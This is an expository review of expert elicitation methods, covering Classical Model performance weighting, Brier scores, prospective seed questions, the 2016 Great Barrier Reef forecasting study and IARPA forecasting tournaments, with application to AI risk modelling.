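# Calibrating AI experts with forecasts that resolve after the elicitation

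## Seed questions whose answers lie in the future

Expert elicitation means obtaining probabilities from specialists, under a set procedure, about matters that data and models cannot settle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise it in 1975, in a study of reactor safety. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe its later spread to fields such as volcanology, public health and ecology. Researchers who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence also use it, because there are no past cases of the accidents and attacks that worry them most to count.

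Experts in an elicitation answer target questions, such as how likely it is that criminals with AI help will cause a billion dollars of damage in some future year. Nobody can check these answers in time to use them. A designer who wants to know how far to trust the experts therefore adds seed questions, also called calibration questions. These cover the same subject but have answers that can be checked, and they serve only to measure how well each expert judges uncertain things. In many studies, the answers to the seed questions are already on record. In others, experts forecast events in the coming months, and researchers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, then use the scores to weight or judge the same experts' answers to the target questions. It is an open question whether accuracy over months shows whose forecasts to trust over decades.

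### Why experts get unequal weights

When ten experts each give a probability, their answers usually have to be combined into one. The simplest method is to weight every expert equally, but experts differ greatly in how well they state their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional elicitations from 2006 to March 2015, in which established specialists gave ranges for quantities that the analysts could check. Only 87 of the experts gave ranges compatible with the outcomes at the usual 5% level of a statistical test. The other 233 did not, and about a third of all the experts missed so badly that bad luck alone would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 tries.

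About four in five panels had at least one expert who passed the test, and two-thirds had two or more. Seed questions are a more direct way to find these experts than reputation, which is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another were related to years of experience and publication records but not to measured performance. They also cite a comparison in which weighting experts by citations could produce combined answers with very low accuracy.

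### The Classical Model

The best-known method for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two co-authors first proposed in 1988. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives its formulas in full.

An expert answers each seed question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of his or her uncertainty. Take the score that the best AI system will reach on some test by next June. An expert who answers 40, 55 and 75 claims a one-in-twenty chance of a score below 40, even odds of a score above or below 55, and a one-in-twenty chance of a score above 75. The three percentiles cut the scale into four intervals, and over many questions the outcomes should fall into them in the shares

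p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

When the answers to N seeds are in, the analyst works out the observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and compares them with p through the statistic

2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

in which an empty interval contributes zero. The sum (statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence) equals zero when s and p agree and grows as they part. If the expert's percentiles are right and the outcomes are independent of one another, then for large N the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because four shares that must add up to one leave three free to vary. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that this distribution yields a value at least as large as the one observed. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

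Colson and Cooke use a simpler calculation to show how fast such probabilities fall. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, the chance that three or more of ten outcomes fall outside them is 7%. The chance is 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more.

Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical ranges on ten seeds, but one expert's medians also match four outcomes exactly. Because of how the method counts outcomes on a boundary, that expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise readers to treat the score as a rough level and mainly check whether it clears a threshold such as 0.05. That advice is hard to reconcile with the next step of the method, which makes weights proportional to scores, so an expert who scores 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of one who scores 0.39.

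An expert can reach high statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be of any use. The second ingredient, information, measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a flat one. For each seed the analyst takes the interval that covers all the experts' answers and the outcome, extends it at both ends (usually by 10%), and calculates

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the fraction of the extended interval that lies in the expert's i-th range. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane obtain 1.14 for the answer 40, 50, 60 and 0.55 for the answer 30, 50, 70. Width is only part of the matter: 15, 17, 75 scores 1.15, because it packs 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The expert's information score is the average over the seeds.

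The performance weight is the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information,

with zero for anyone whose statistical accuracy lies below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights so that they add up to one and averages the experts' distributions for each target question in those proportions. In the optimised version the analyst tries the possible cut-offs and keeps the one under which the combined answer itself scores best on the seeds. Within one study information typically varies by a factor of about three and statistical accuracy by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy therefore decides nearly everything, and an overconfident expert cannot win weight back with narrow ranges.

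Colson and Cooke illustrate the result with a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion. Two experts received weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven received zero. The weighted combination scored 0.93 on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. Its median estimates of the damage were close to those from equal weights, but the equal-weight 90% ranges were a third wider on average.

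Testing performance weights on the same seeds used to set them overstates their benefit. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in 26 of 33 studies, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from information, which was twice as high as under equal weights. Statistical accuracy on the held-out seeds was only about three-quarters of its value under equal weights, so a user who needs well-calibrated ranges more than narrow ones has less to gain from performance weights.

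Testing on held-out seeds also measures performance only on seed questions. None of the 33 studies has outcomes for its target questions, and only two of 45 earlier studies do. As Hanea and Nane write, one of the method's main assumptions remains that good performance on seeds carries over to targets.

### Yes/no events and the Brier score

Many questions about the future have no percentiles: a law passes by December or it does not. For such events experts state a probability, and the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions:

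Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and an expert who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. An expert who believes the chance is q and states f can expect a score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when f equals q, so experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

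Cooke objects to adding up scores question by question because the total hides whether an expert's stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. In his example, an expert who gives a coin of unknown make a 50% chance of heads receives the same total whether 100 tosses bring 50 heads or 100. The objection is right about one expert's score taken alone, but it is much weaker when several experts answer the same questions. If all 100 tosses came up heads, a colleague who said 90% would have a Brier score of only 0.01 per toss, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for the expert who said 50%. Brier scores from different sets of questions are still hard to compare, because some questions are harder than others.

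Hanea and Nane advise against mixing percentile questions and yes/no questions in one application of the Classical Model, and want the seed questions to have the same form as the target questions. They see no reason to expect skill at one task to transfer to another, and they cite two studies suggesting that experts who are good at percentiles are, if anything, worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This advice is hard to follow for AI risk, because the target questions often ask for the probability of a single event, while much of what one can check within a year, such as benchmark scores or investment, is a quantity.

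### Prospective and retrospective seeds

A retrospective seed question is about a past fact that the designer assumes the expert does not know, while a prospective one is about an event that has not happened when the expert answers.

Guides to the Classical Model tend to recommend seed questions whose answers arrive after the elicitation, at least as an ideal. Hanea and Nane rate predictions within the subject of the elicitation as the most desirable seeds. They consider past facts within the subject and predictions from a neighbouring subject reasonable, and past facts from a neighbouring subject a last resort. They say most studies settle for the reasonable options. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* also describes the ideal seed as one whose answer becomes known soon after the elicitation, but says this is not always possible. TU Delft's lecture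 notes *How does the questionnaire for an structure expert judgment elicitation look like?* describe seeds as questions whose answers the analyst knows or will know, such as the maximum temperature next Saturday, without ranking one kind above the other.

In this literature, "prediction" covers more than prospective seeds. In Hanea and Nane's example, experts are asked in November 2019 for the share of unvaccinated children in Europe between 2015 and 2018, when the only source is a World Health Organization report due that December. The figure is unpublished, but the period it describes is already over. The Great Lakes seeds similarly concerned figures for 2006 that two US agencies released after the experts had answered. Experts cannot look up the answers to such seeds, but the seeds do not test whether an expert can tell what is about to change, which a question about AI in 2035 requires.

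### What the wait buys and what it costs

Experts cannot look up the answer to a forecast question, which matters most when they work remotely. With retrospective seeds, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, if only by video call, while the expert answers. They drop this requirement if all the seeds are predictions, which allows a larger and more geographically spread panel for the same money. However, Colson and Cooke note that experts in a group of remote World Health Organization elicitations performed worse than those in the 33 studies, possibly because the elicitations were remote.

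Experts will recognise some seed questions about past figures as tests, as Hanea and Nane observe, but a prospective seed about next spring may not stand out beside a target question about 2030. The designer also cannot choose prospective seeds based on their answers, because the answers are not yet known.

The larger advantage of using forecasts as seeds is that they make the expert weigh trends, delays and possible surprises, as the target question does. Someone with a good memory for published figures can do well on retrospective seeds, and Hanea and Nane warn against seeds that amount to a memory test. Forecast seeds still differ from the target question, however. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts extend their knowledge to an adjacent subject, and the difference between forecasting six months ahead and ten years ahead may matter just as much.

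A disadvantage of prospective seeds is the wait for answers. Every weight is provisional until the last question resolves, whereas retrospective seeds let the analyst compute weights the same day and even show the experts their results before they turn to the target questions. Some prospective seeds never resolve, as happened in a 2016 study of the Great Barrier Reef. Panel members also drop out during the wait, a familiar problem in long-running economic surveys. As a stopgap, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest about threats to humanity, used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts.

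The early results are also a biased sample. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" can resolve before December only if the event happens. Until the deadline, the resolved questions therefore over-represent events that occurred, and experts who lean towards yes look better than they are. An analyst can avoid this bias by waiting until each question's deadline to score it, but this delays the results.

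Another problem is that the chi-square test assumes independent outcomes, while a single surprise can affect many forecasts for the same few months. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the capabilities of language models tend to move together. One unexpectedly strong model could push a dozen benchmark scores above an expert's 95th percentile, and the test would count that one failure as twelve independent ones.

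### Two experts and twelve seeds

In an invented example, experts A and B have equal information scores, so their weights depend only on statistical accuracy. Each answers twelve prospective seed questions and one target question, the probability of some event in 2035. A says 10% and B says 40%. On the day of the elicitation, no accuracy scores exist yet, so the provisional weights are equal and the combined answer is 25%.

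Some months later, four seeds have resolved. The outcomes fall (0, 2, 2, 0) across A's four intervals and (1, 1, 1, 1) across B's. For A, the statistic is 8 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.84, and the statistical accuracy is also 0.84. For B, the statistic is 8 × [0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45)] = 4.09, and the accuracy is 0.25. When all twelve seeds have resolved, the statistic is 0.50 for A and 12.26 for B.

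| Seeds resolved | A's outcomes | B's outcomes | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Weights A:B | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | 50:50 | 25% |
| 4 | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.25 | 77:23 | 17% |
| 12 | (1, 5, 5, 1) | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0.92 | 0.007 | 99:1 | 10% |

Neither expert has changed an answer. At both dates, half the outcomes fall outside B's ranges, which should contain nine in ten. This could be bad luck with four seeds, but that is very unlikely with twelve, when a cut-off at 0.05 would also remove B's remaining 1% weight.

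The row for four seeds is unreliable because the chi-square distribution approximates the statistic well only when N is large. Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the fit is poor even at ten seeds. With four seeds, one can instead calculate the exact values by listing every possible combination of outcomes. A's result is the best attainable, so its exact value is 1, compared with 0.84 from the approximation. B's exact value is 0.21. With these values, the weights become 83:17 and the combined answer becomes 15%.

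Luck affects the answer more than the approximation does. If one of A's outcomes had landed just below the 5th percentile instead of just above it, A's accuracy by the usual formula would have been 0.48, the weights would have been 66:34 and the answer would have been 20%.

Real panels behave similarly. Colson and Cooke (2017) report that removing one seed can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. In their 33 studies, the weights stabilized only once the calculation included about 70% of the seeds. Weights published after the first few resolutions are therefore quite noisy. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 in a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. A designer who expects some seeds to fail should start with more.

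The example also breaks the rule against mixing question forms, because A and B give percentiles for the seeds but a probability for the target. A stricter design would either use yes/no seeds and compare A's and B's Brier scores, or make the target a quantity, such as the year in which the event occurs.

### Old answers or new ones

By the time the weights are ready, the experts' answers to the target questions are months old. The designer can apply the weights to those answers or ask the experts the target questions again.

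Freezing the experts' answers means that each expert's score and answers come from the same week and the same knowledge, and no expert can shift towards a colleague who turned out to be doing well. The weakness is that the answers can go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes two large surveys of experts held a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. A panel whose answers were frozen through that year would have carried the old date into its result. Weighting the experts by their scores could not have corrected this if the good forecasters had changed their views along with the rest.

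Asking the experts again gives current answers, but the experts will have changed. They have followed a year of news and seen their own results. B now knows that half the outcomes fell outside ranges meant to hold 90% of them, and may well be more careful. Suppose B comes down to 20% while A stays at 10%. The late weights still give 10% and equal weights give 15%, but the late weights are no longer clearly better, because they reflect overconfidence that B may have corrected. B may also have changed the estimate and still be overconfident. Only new seed questions could settle this, and they would take months to resolve.

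If the budget allows, it seems best to keep the experts' old answers and also collect new ones after the seed questions resolve. Comparing the old answers under late weights, calculated after the seed questions resolve, with the same answers under equal weights isolates the effect of the weighting. Comparing old and new answers under equal weights shows what the experts have learned. An analyst who has only new answers under late weights cannot separate the two effects. The plan ought to specify from the start which version counts as the result, since an analyst who chose afterwards could pick the more welcome number. The Classical Model already has experts and analysts commit in advance to the rule for combining answers.

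### Practice in AI risk modelling

In AI risk work from 2025 and 2026, calibration exercises serve mainly to train experts. Researchers could also use the scores to weight experts' estimates, but mostly they have not yet done so. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the two methods that Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, treat as the leading proposals. Murray and Barrett's team, from SaferAI, splits a scenario such as a ransomware attack into parts: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate these parts for increasingly capable language models.

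Specialists in computer security may have little practice with probabilities, so Murray and colleagues give them advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. They also bring in superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, to probe the specialists' reasoning. The simulation that combines the estimates then samples the experts uniformly, which gives each expert equal weight.

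The extra work is probably not the main obstacle to scored weights. One of these risk models often has tens of parameters, most of them with an estimate for each of about five levels of AI ability, and can take an expert up to a month of part-time effort. Fifteen seeds would add little to that. Outcomes are the scarcer thing. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observe that the catastrophes in question have not occurred, that near misses are badly documented, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the weaknesses of the neighbouring field that tries to date the arrival of human-level AI, and recommend support for tournaments on intermediate milestones. (By their own account language models did the primary drafting of the report, with researchers directing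 and checking.)

Jackson and colleagues do mention a method similar to performance weighting, in which weather forecasters combine several models and weight each by its predictive skill. The workshop's participants saw merit in running several AI risk models side by side. The method would weight these models instead of people, but it would still need resolved outcomes.

In this work, Murray and colleagues come closest to using prospective seeds, because they intend to register predictions about uplift studies in advance. An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates before feeding them into the model. Both groups want to check the model, but the same experiment would also score the experts if each wrote down a 5th, 50th and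 95th percentile for the size of the effect before the trial began. These seeds would be close to the target questions, but it would be difficult to get enough of them. Uplift studies take a lot of money and labour, their results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date, and the surprises in fifteen seeds drawn from two or three trials would again be correlated.

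## The Great Barrier Reef study of 2016

Ecologists have carried out this design in full, from inviting the experts to weighting them. In March 2016 a University of Melbourne team asked marine scientists and others to forecast what monitoring programmes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef would record in the coming months. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe the elicitation and the first scoring in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used the same forecasts to weight the forecasters with the Classical Model.

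### Fourteen questions about coming measurements

Official assessments of the reef depend heavily on expert judgement, mostly given in categories from "very good" to "very poor". Hemming and colleagues wanted numbers they could check, and the reef suited them because many programmes measure it often. They took the topics for their questions from an official 2014 report on the reef's condition, and the agencies that collect the data reviewed the wording.

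Seven of the 14 questions concerned living things: the density of crown-of-thorns starfish (which eat coral) at Rib Reef, the number of reefs out of 24 with at least 1% bleaching, detections of the Asian green mussel, the prevalence of a coral disease, the commercial catch of coral trout, shark control, and turtle strandings. The other seven were physical: the discharge of the Burdekin River, the number of days with water above 28°C, chlorophyll, turbidity, wind speed, air temperature, and the sea-surface temperature in a region of the Pacific.

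All of these are quantities, so they fit the Classical Model's percentile format. They are less suited to its assumption of independent outcomes, because bleaching, warm-water days, air temperature and Pacific sea temperature all depend partly on the same season. An expert who misjudged that season could miss on all four.

### Two private estimates and a discussion

Participants followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) traces it to Australian government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, the control of pests and diseases. Each participant first studies the questions alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows each group its members' anonymous answers and leads a discussion, after which everyone gives a second private estimate.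 The analyst averages the second estimates. Members do not have to agree; the discussion is meant to clear up misread questions and bring out evidence that some of them lack.

The starfish question asked for a density, measured as the number of starfish divers count per two-minute tow. In one group, every member but one expected 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three members revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The survey found 0.14. The revised mean was still above 0.22, the density at which the Australian Institute of Marine Science considers an outbreak to be starting, while the survey result was below it.

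For each quantity, participants answered four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how the value could turn out unusually low or high before they settle on a best estimate. The fourth question replaces the fixed percentiles of the Classical Model. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

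The analyst then has to bring everyone's intervals to a common level. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, the new bounds are

lower = B − (B − L) · S/C

upper = B + (U − B) · S/C.

A participant who gives a low estimate of 2, a high estimate of 10 and a best guess of 5, with 60% confidence in the range, gets an adjusted 80% interval from 1 to 11.7. Participants saw their adjusted intervals before the second round and could change any that did not match their beliefs.

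### From 305 invitations to 58 forecasters

| Date in 2016 | Step | People |
|---|---|---|
| February | Personal invitations by email | 305 invited |
| 1 March | Teleconference, then questions by email | 101 had consented |
| Mid-March | First estimates | 76 answered |
| 18 to 30 March | Feedback and discussion by email | 8 random groups |
| 4 April | Second estimates close | 58 remained |
| 12 May | First outcome | |
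| 5 October | Last outcome | |

The organisers sent about five invitations for every forecaster who finished. Eighteen people withdrew between the two rounds, mostly because they had too much other work. Their first estimates were about as good as everyone else's, but the others improved theirs by revising them, and keeping the old answers in the group averages made the averages slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group so that enough remain.

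All of these losses came during the five weeks of the elicitation. The study lost no participants during the six months of waiting, because the analysts needed nothing more from anyone after 4 April. A design that asks the experts the target questions again after the seeds resolve could also lose participants during the wait.

The first media reports of coral bleaching appeared towards the end of round 1, while the elicitation was still under way, and by the end of the discussion they appeared almost daily. The reports conflicted, and many concerned the warmer north of the reef, whereas the question was about reefs in the south. Participants generally raised their estimates. Forecasts of the same event from early March and early April were therefore based on different information. To compare experts fairly, a designer should keep the answering period short or at least record when each answer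 arrived.

### Late data and a lost question

The question about the number of days with water above 28°C resolved first, on 12 May. The last two, on chlorophyll and turbidity, resolved on 5 October. The instruments had recorded the data, but the team had trouble reaching the data loggers.

The question on turtle strandings never resolved. The methods for collecting and reporting strandings changed without warning during the survey period, which the organisers could not control, and Hemming and colleagues had no figure they could fairly compare with the forecasts. They dropped the question and scored the other 13. Retrospective seed questions avoid this risk because their answers are already recorded when the experts are asked.

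### The first scores

In the 2018 analysis, Hemming and colleagues counted how many outcomes fell inside each participant's 80% intervals. In round 1 the median was 69%, both for individuals and for groups. After the discussion the median group reached 77%, or 10 outcomes out of 13.

The team scored the best estimates separately. They rescaled each question so that the lowest best estimate from any participant became 0 and the highest became 1, and then calculated

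error = (1/N) · Σ |log₁₀((xᵢ + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))|,

where xᵢ is the rescaled outcome and bᵢ the rescaled estimate. Lower is better. The median for individuals fell from 0.042 in round 1 to 0.035 in round 2, and the median for groups from about 0.03 to 0.027. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Since no control group revised its answers without a discussion, a second look alone might have produced the gain.

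A single extreme guess can make this measure much less sensitive to errors. One participant first estimated the starfish density at about 60, which widened the scale so much that a guess of 0.5 scores less than 0.003 worse than a perfect guess, even though 0.5 would indicate an outbreak and the true density did not.

The scores support testing experts instead of relying on their reputation. Years of experience and self-rated expertise were not significantly related to accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate or best-calibrated participants. The only strong difference was by gender. The median man's 80% intervals contained 61% of the outcomes and the median woman's contained 81%, and women gave somewhat wider intervals. An average over all 58 participants did no better than an average over a typical group of five to nine.

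### Weights from the Classical Model

Participants had not given percentiles, so for the 2020 reanalysis Hemming and colleagues adjusted the intervals to 90% and assumed that the bounds were the 5th and 95th percentiles and the best estimate was the median. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, an interval with an 80% chance of containing the true value must widen by 28% to reach 90%. The adjustment formula widens it by only 12.5%, which raises the chance to about 85%. This probably made some participants look more overconfident than they were.

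Zeros caused a second problem. Some participants gave zero as both their lowest value and their best estimate, which a continuous distribution does not allow, so the analysts replaced the zeros with tiny positive numbers. On two questions the outcome was zero, which fell just below the adjusted intervals of people who had predicted it correctly, so it counted as a miss. When the team corrected for this, median statistical accuracy rose under every weighting they tried. They advise against using counts that are often zero as seeds for the Classical Model. This matters for AI risk, where the number of serious incidents of a given kind in six months will often be zero.

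Before that correction, 23 of the 58 participants (40%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, compared with 27% in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. These volunteers answered by email, so remote elicitation does not have to produce poor results, although they also had the benefit of a discussion and a second attempt.

Hemming and colleagues then combined the forecasts within each of the eight groups in several ways. Averaging percentiles means taking separate means of the members' lower bounds, medians and upper bounds. The Classical Model with equal weights instead averages the members' whole distributions. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 40 to 50, averaging percentiles gives 25 to 35, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging distributions gives a range from roughly 10 to 50, which still shows the disagreement.

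The team also tried two versions of performance weights with an optimised cut-off. One gives each expert the same weight on every question. The other gives an expert more weight on questions where his or her distribution is more concentrated. The table gives the median over the eight groups. The combined score is statistical accuracy times information.

| Method | Combined score | Statistical accuracy | Information |
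|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged percentiles | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Optimised, same weight on every question | 0.50 | 0.36 | at least 1.56 |
| Optimised, weight varies by question | 0.60 | 0.36 | at least 1.56 |

As in Colson and Cooke's tests, performance weights improved the combined score by making the distributions more informative. They did not change median statistical accuracy. Nor did they reliably improve the best estimates, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a single number from the panel. Under the optimised versions, some groups' best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

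Changing the method of equal weighting made a larger difference than adding performance weights. Averaging the experts' distributions instead of their percentiles raised the median combined score by 0.27, and the better of the optimised weightings added another 0.19. The first change needs no seed questions. Averaged percentiles give narrower ranges, and Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, treats the trade-off between narrow ranges and overconfidence as a value judgement.

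### How much one outcome matters

With 13 seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have 0.65 outcomes below the 5th percentile, 5.85 in each of the two middle intervals and 0.65 above the 95th. Because the counts must be whole numbers, the closest possible results are (1, 6, 5, 1) and its mirror image, which give a statistic of 0.46 and a statistical accuracy of 0.93, the highest score available.

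No participant reached it. The best score was 0.53, from a statistic of 2.22. An expert gets this score with (2, 5, 5, 1), where three outcomes instead of two lie outside the 90% interval. If two experts had equal information and differed only in this one outcome, the expert with two outside would get 64% of the weight and the other 36%. A slightly warmer week or a delayed survey could change that outcome, and with it which expert gets more weight.

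The score can also reject an expert whose intervals are about the right width. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, nine of ten outcomes fall inside an expert's 90% intervals, but all nine lie below the median, so the expert's statistical accuracy is only 0.003. This bias is a fault if the experts' whole distributions go into a simulation, but a user who cares only about the outer bounds may not want to discard this expert.

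### Whether the effort paid

Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them. By their count, performance weights won this kind of test in 76 of 78 earlier studies, a larger share than in Colson and Cooke's tests on held-out seeds. One would therefore expect a gain from 0.41 to 0.60 even if the weights were somewhat less useful on new questions. The data are public, so an analyst could set the weights with the questions that resolved first and test them on the later ones. With only 13 questions, though, each half would be too small to show much.

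The study also had no target questions in the strict sense. Its forecasts resembled the judgements that reef managers need, but all of them resolved within about six months, and the team did not ask participants about the reef in 2030 or 2040. The study therefore cannot show whether the 23 participants who passed the test would also be better at forecasting the distant future. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because Hemming and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the past data in the questionnaire, and some comments suggested that people had simply extended a linear trend. This worked fairly well, but the team questions how such judgements would hold up if conditions moved far from the earlier data. A six-month test may give the same score to someone who extends the trend and someone who understands what could change it.

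The 2018 paper is confident about the IDEA protocol, which needed little more than a conference call, email, PDF forms and standard statistics. The 2020 paper is more reserved about adding performance weights. It calls the improvement modest, stresses that it is not guaranteed in other cases, and leaves decision-makers to judge whether it justifies the time and expense. It considers the main benefit of seeds to be evidence about which way of combining the answers works best, even if that is equal weights. Where money is short, it considers equal weights an effective alternative, and better than relying on a single expert with good credentials.

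They point to two studies of the North American Great Lakes as examples where the expense was justified. The researchers in those studies cited the immense value of the fisheries and the possibility of lawsuits over mismanagement. The stakes in AI risk are easily high enough by that standard, but finding suitable questions may be harder. Even with all the monitoring on the reef, Hemming and colleagues had difficulty writing questions about future events for which they could get data within three to six months.

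## Updating weights as questions close in a US intelligence forecasting tournament

The reef study asked all its questions at once, and its analysts waited about half a year for the last outcome. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Questions opened and closed continually, so researchers could revise the weights every few days. Five university-based groups competed to find the best way to collect and combine probabilities for world events.

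The Good Judgment Project, a team from the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Its members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov. According to Atanasov (2021), the data from the four years contain more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions.

### Volunteers and world events

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe the tournament's first two seasons, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013. The team recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. The forecasters' average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Few can have been experts on more than a handful of the topics.

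IARPA chose the questions, which kept the research groups from picking ones that suited their methods. The 199 questions in the two seasons included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Three-quarters had two possible answers, and most of the others had three to five. The questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 109.

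Participants picked the questions they wanted and could revise a forecast until the question closed. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season received $150 after the first season or $250 after the second, regardless of accuracy. Only 7% dropped out during the first season and 3% during the second. But 1,593 people started the first season and 943 the second, so far more participants probably left between the seasons than during them.

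### Scores that change with every closing

The tournament used a form of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all the answer options. For a yes/no question, this is twice the score defined earlier, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Participants saw scores averaged over the days a question was open. Suppose someone says 60% for the first half of the period and 90% for the second half, and the event happens. Their forecasts score 0.32 in the first half and 0.02 in the second, for an average of 0.17. Giving every option equal probability would have scored an average of 0.53 across all questions, and the participants averaged 0.30.

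Two seasons of about nine months with 199 questions work out at one closing every three days. The team recalculated everyone's score each time. Because people had answered different questions, some harder than others, Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores for their analysis: they measured how far each person's score on a question lay from the average on that question, in standard deviations. After n questions, a forecaster's running average is

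new average = old average + (latest score − old average)/n.

If a forecaster's average is zero, a miss three standard deviations worse than the rest worsens it by 0.6 on the fifth question and by 0.06 on the fiftieth. Forecasters' averages over the two seasons had a standard deviation of only 0.29, so one such miss in the first five questions can move someone from the middle of the field to near the bottom. A designer with a steady flow of questions can calculate weights almost at once, but the first weights mostly reflect luck.

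A steady flow of questions also reduces the advantage that early closings give to forecasters who lean towards yes. After the first few months, the running scores include questions from earlier batches that reached their deadlines without the event happening.

### How many closed questions it takes

Mellers and colleagues tested how soon skill shows by ranking forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average forecaster had tried 15. They followed the 100 best and the 100 worst over the remaining 174 questions. The gap in accuracy between the two groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted for the rest of the two years, whereas it would have vanished if accuracy had been luck.

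This comparison uses only the two ends of a sample of 743 people, so it does not show that 25 questions can sort the 543 in between. Some of the persistence may also come from the forecasters' circumstances. The researchers had randomly assigned some people to training in probability and some to work in groups of about 15. Both improved accuracy, and people kept these assignments in the second season.

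Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, asked when a forecaster's track record becomes more useful than what a researcher can learn about them on the first day. They used data from a successor tournament that IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019. In the first season, 326 volunteers forecast on 188 questions. In the second, 547 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, forecast on 398 questions.

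Before forecasting began, participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, and gave their age, gender and education. Himmelstein and colleagues checked at regular intervals how well this information and past performance each predicted accuracy on questions that closed later. In both seasons, past performance was the stronger predictor once 20 questions had closed.

Past performance included how active people had been and how accurate. Until 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. A stricter test, which penalises a model for each added variable, showed no clear benefit from performance data until 60 questions had closed. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in every session, so they differed less in activity. For them, past accuracy was the best predictor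 from the first check, after 20 questions had closed.

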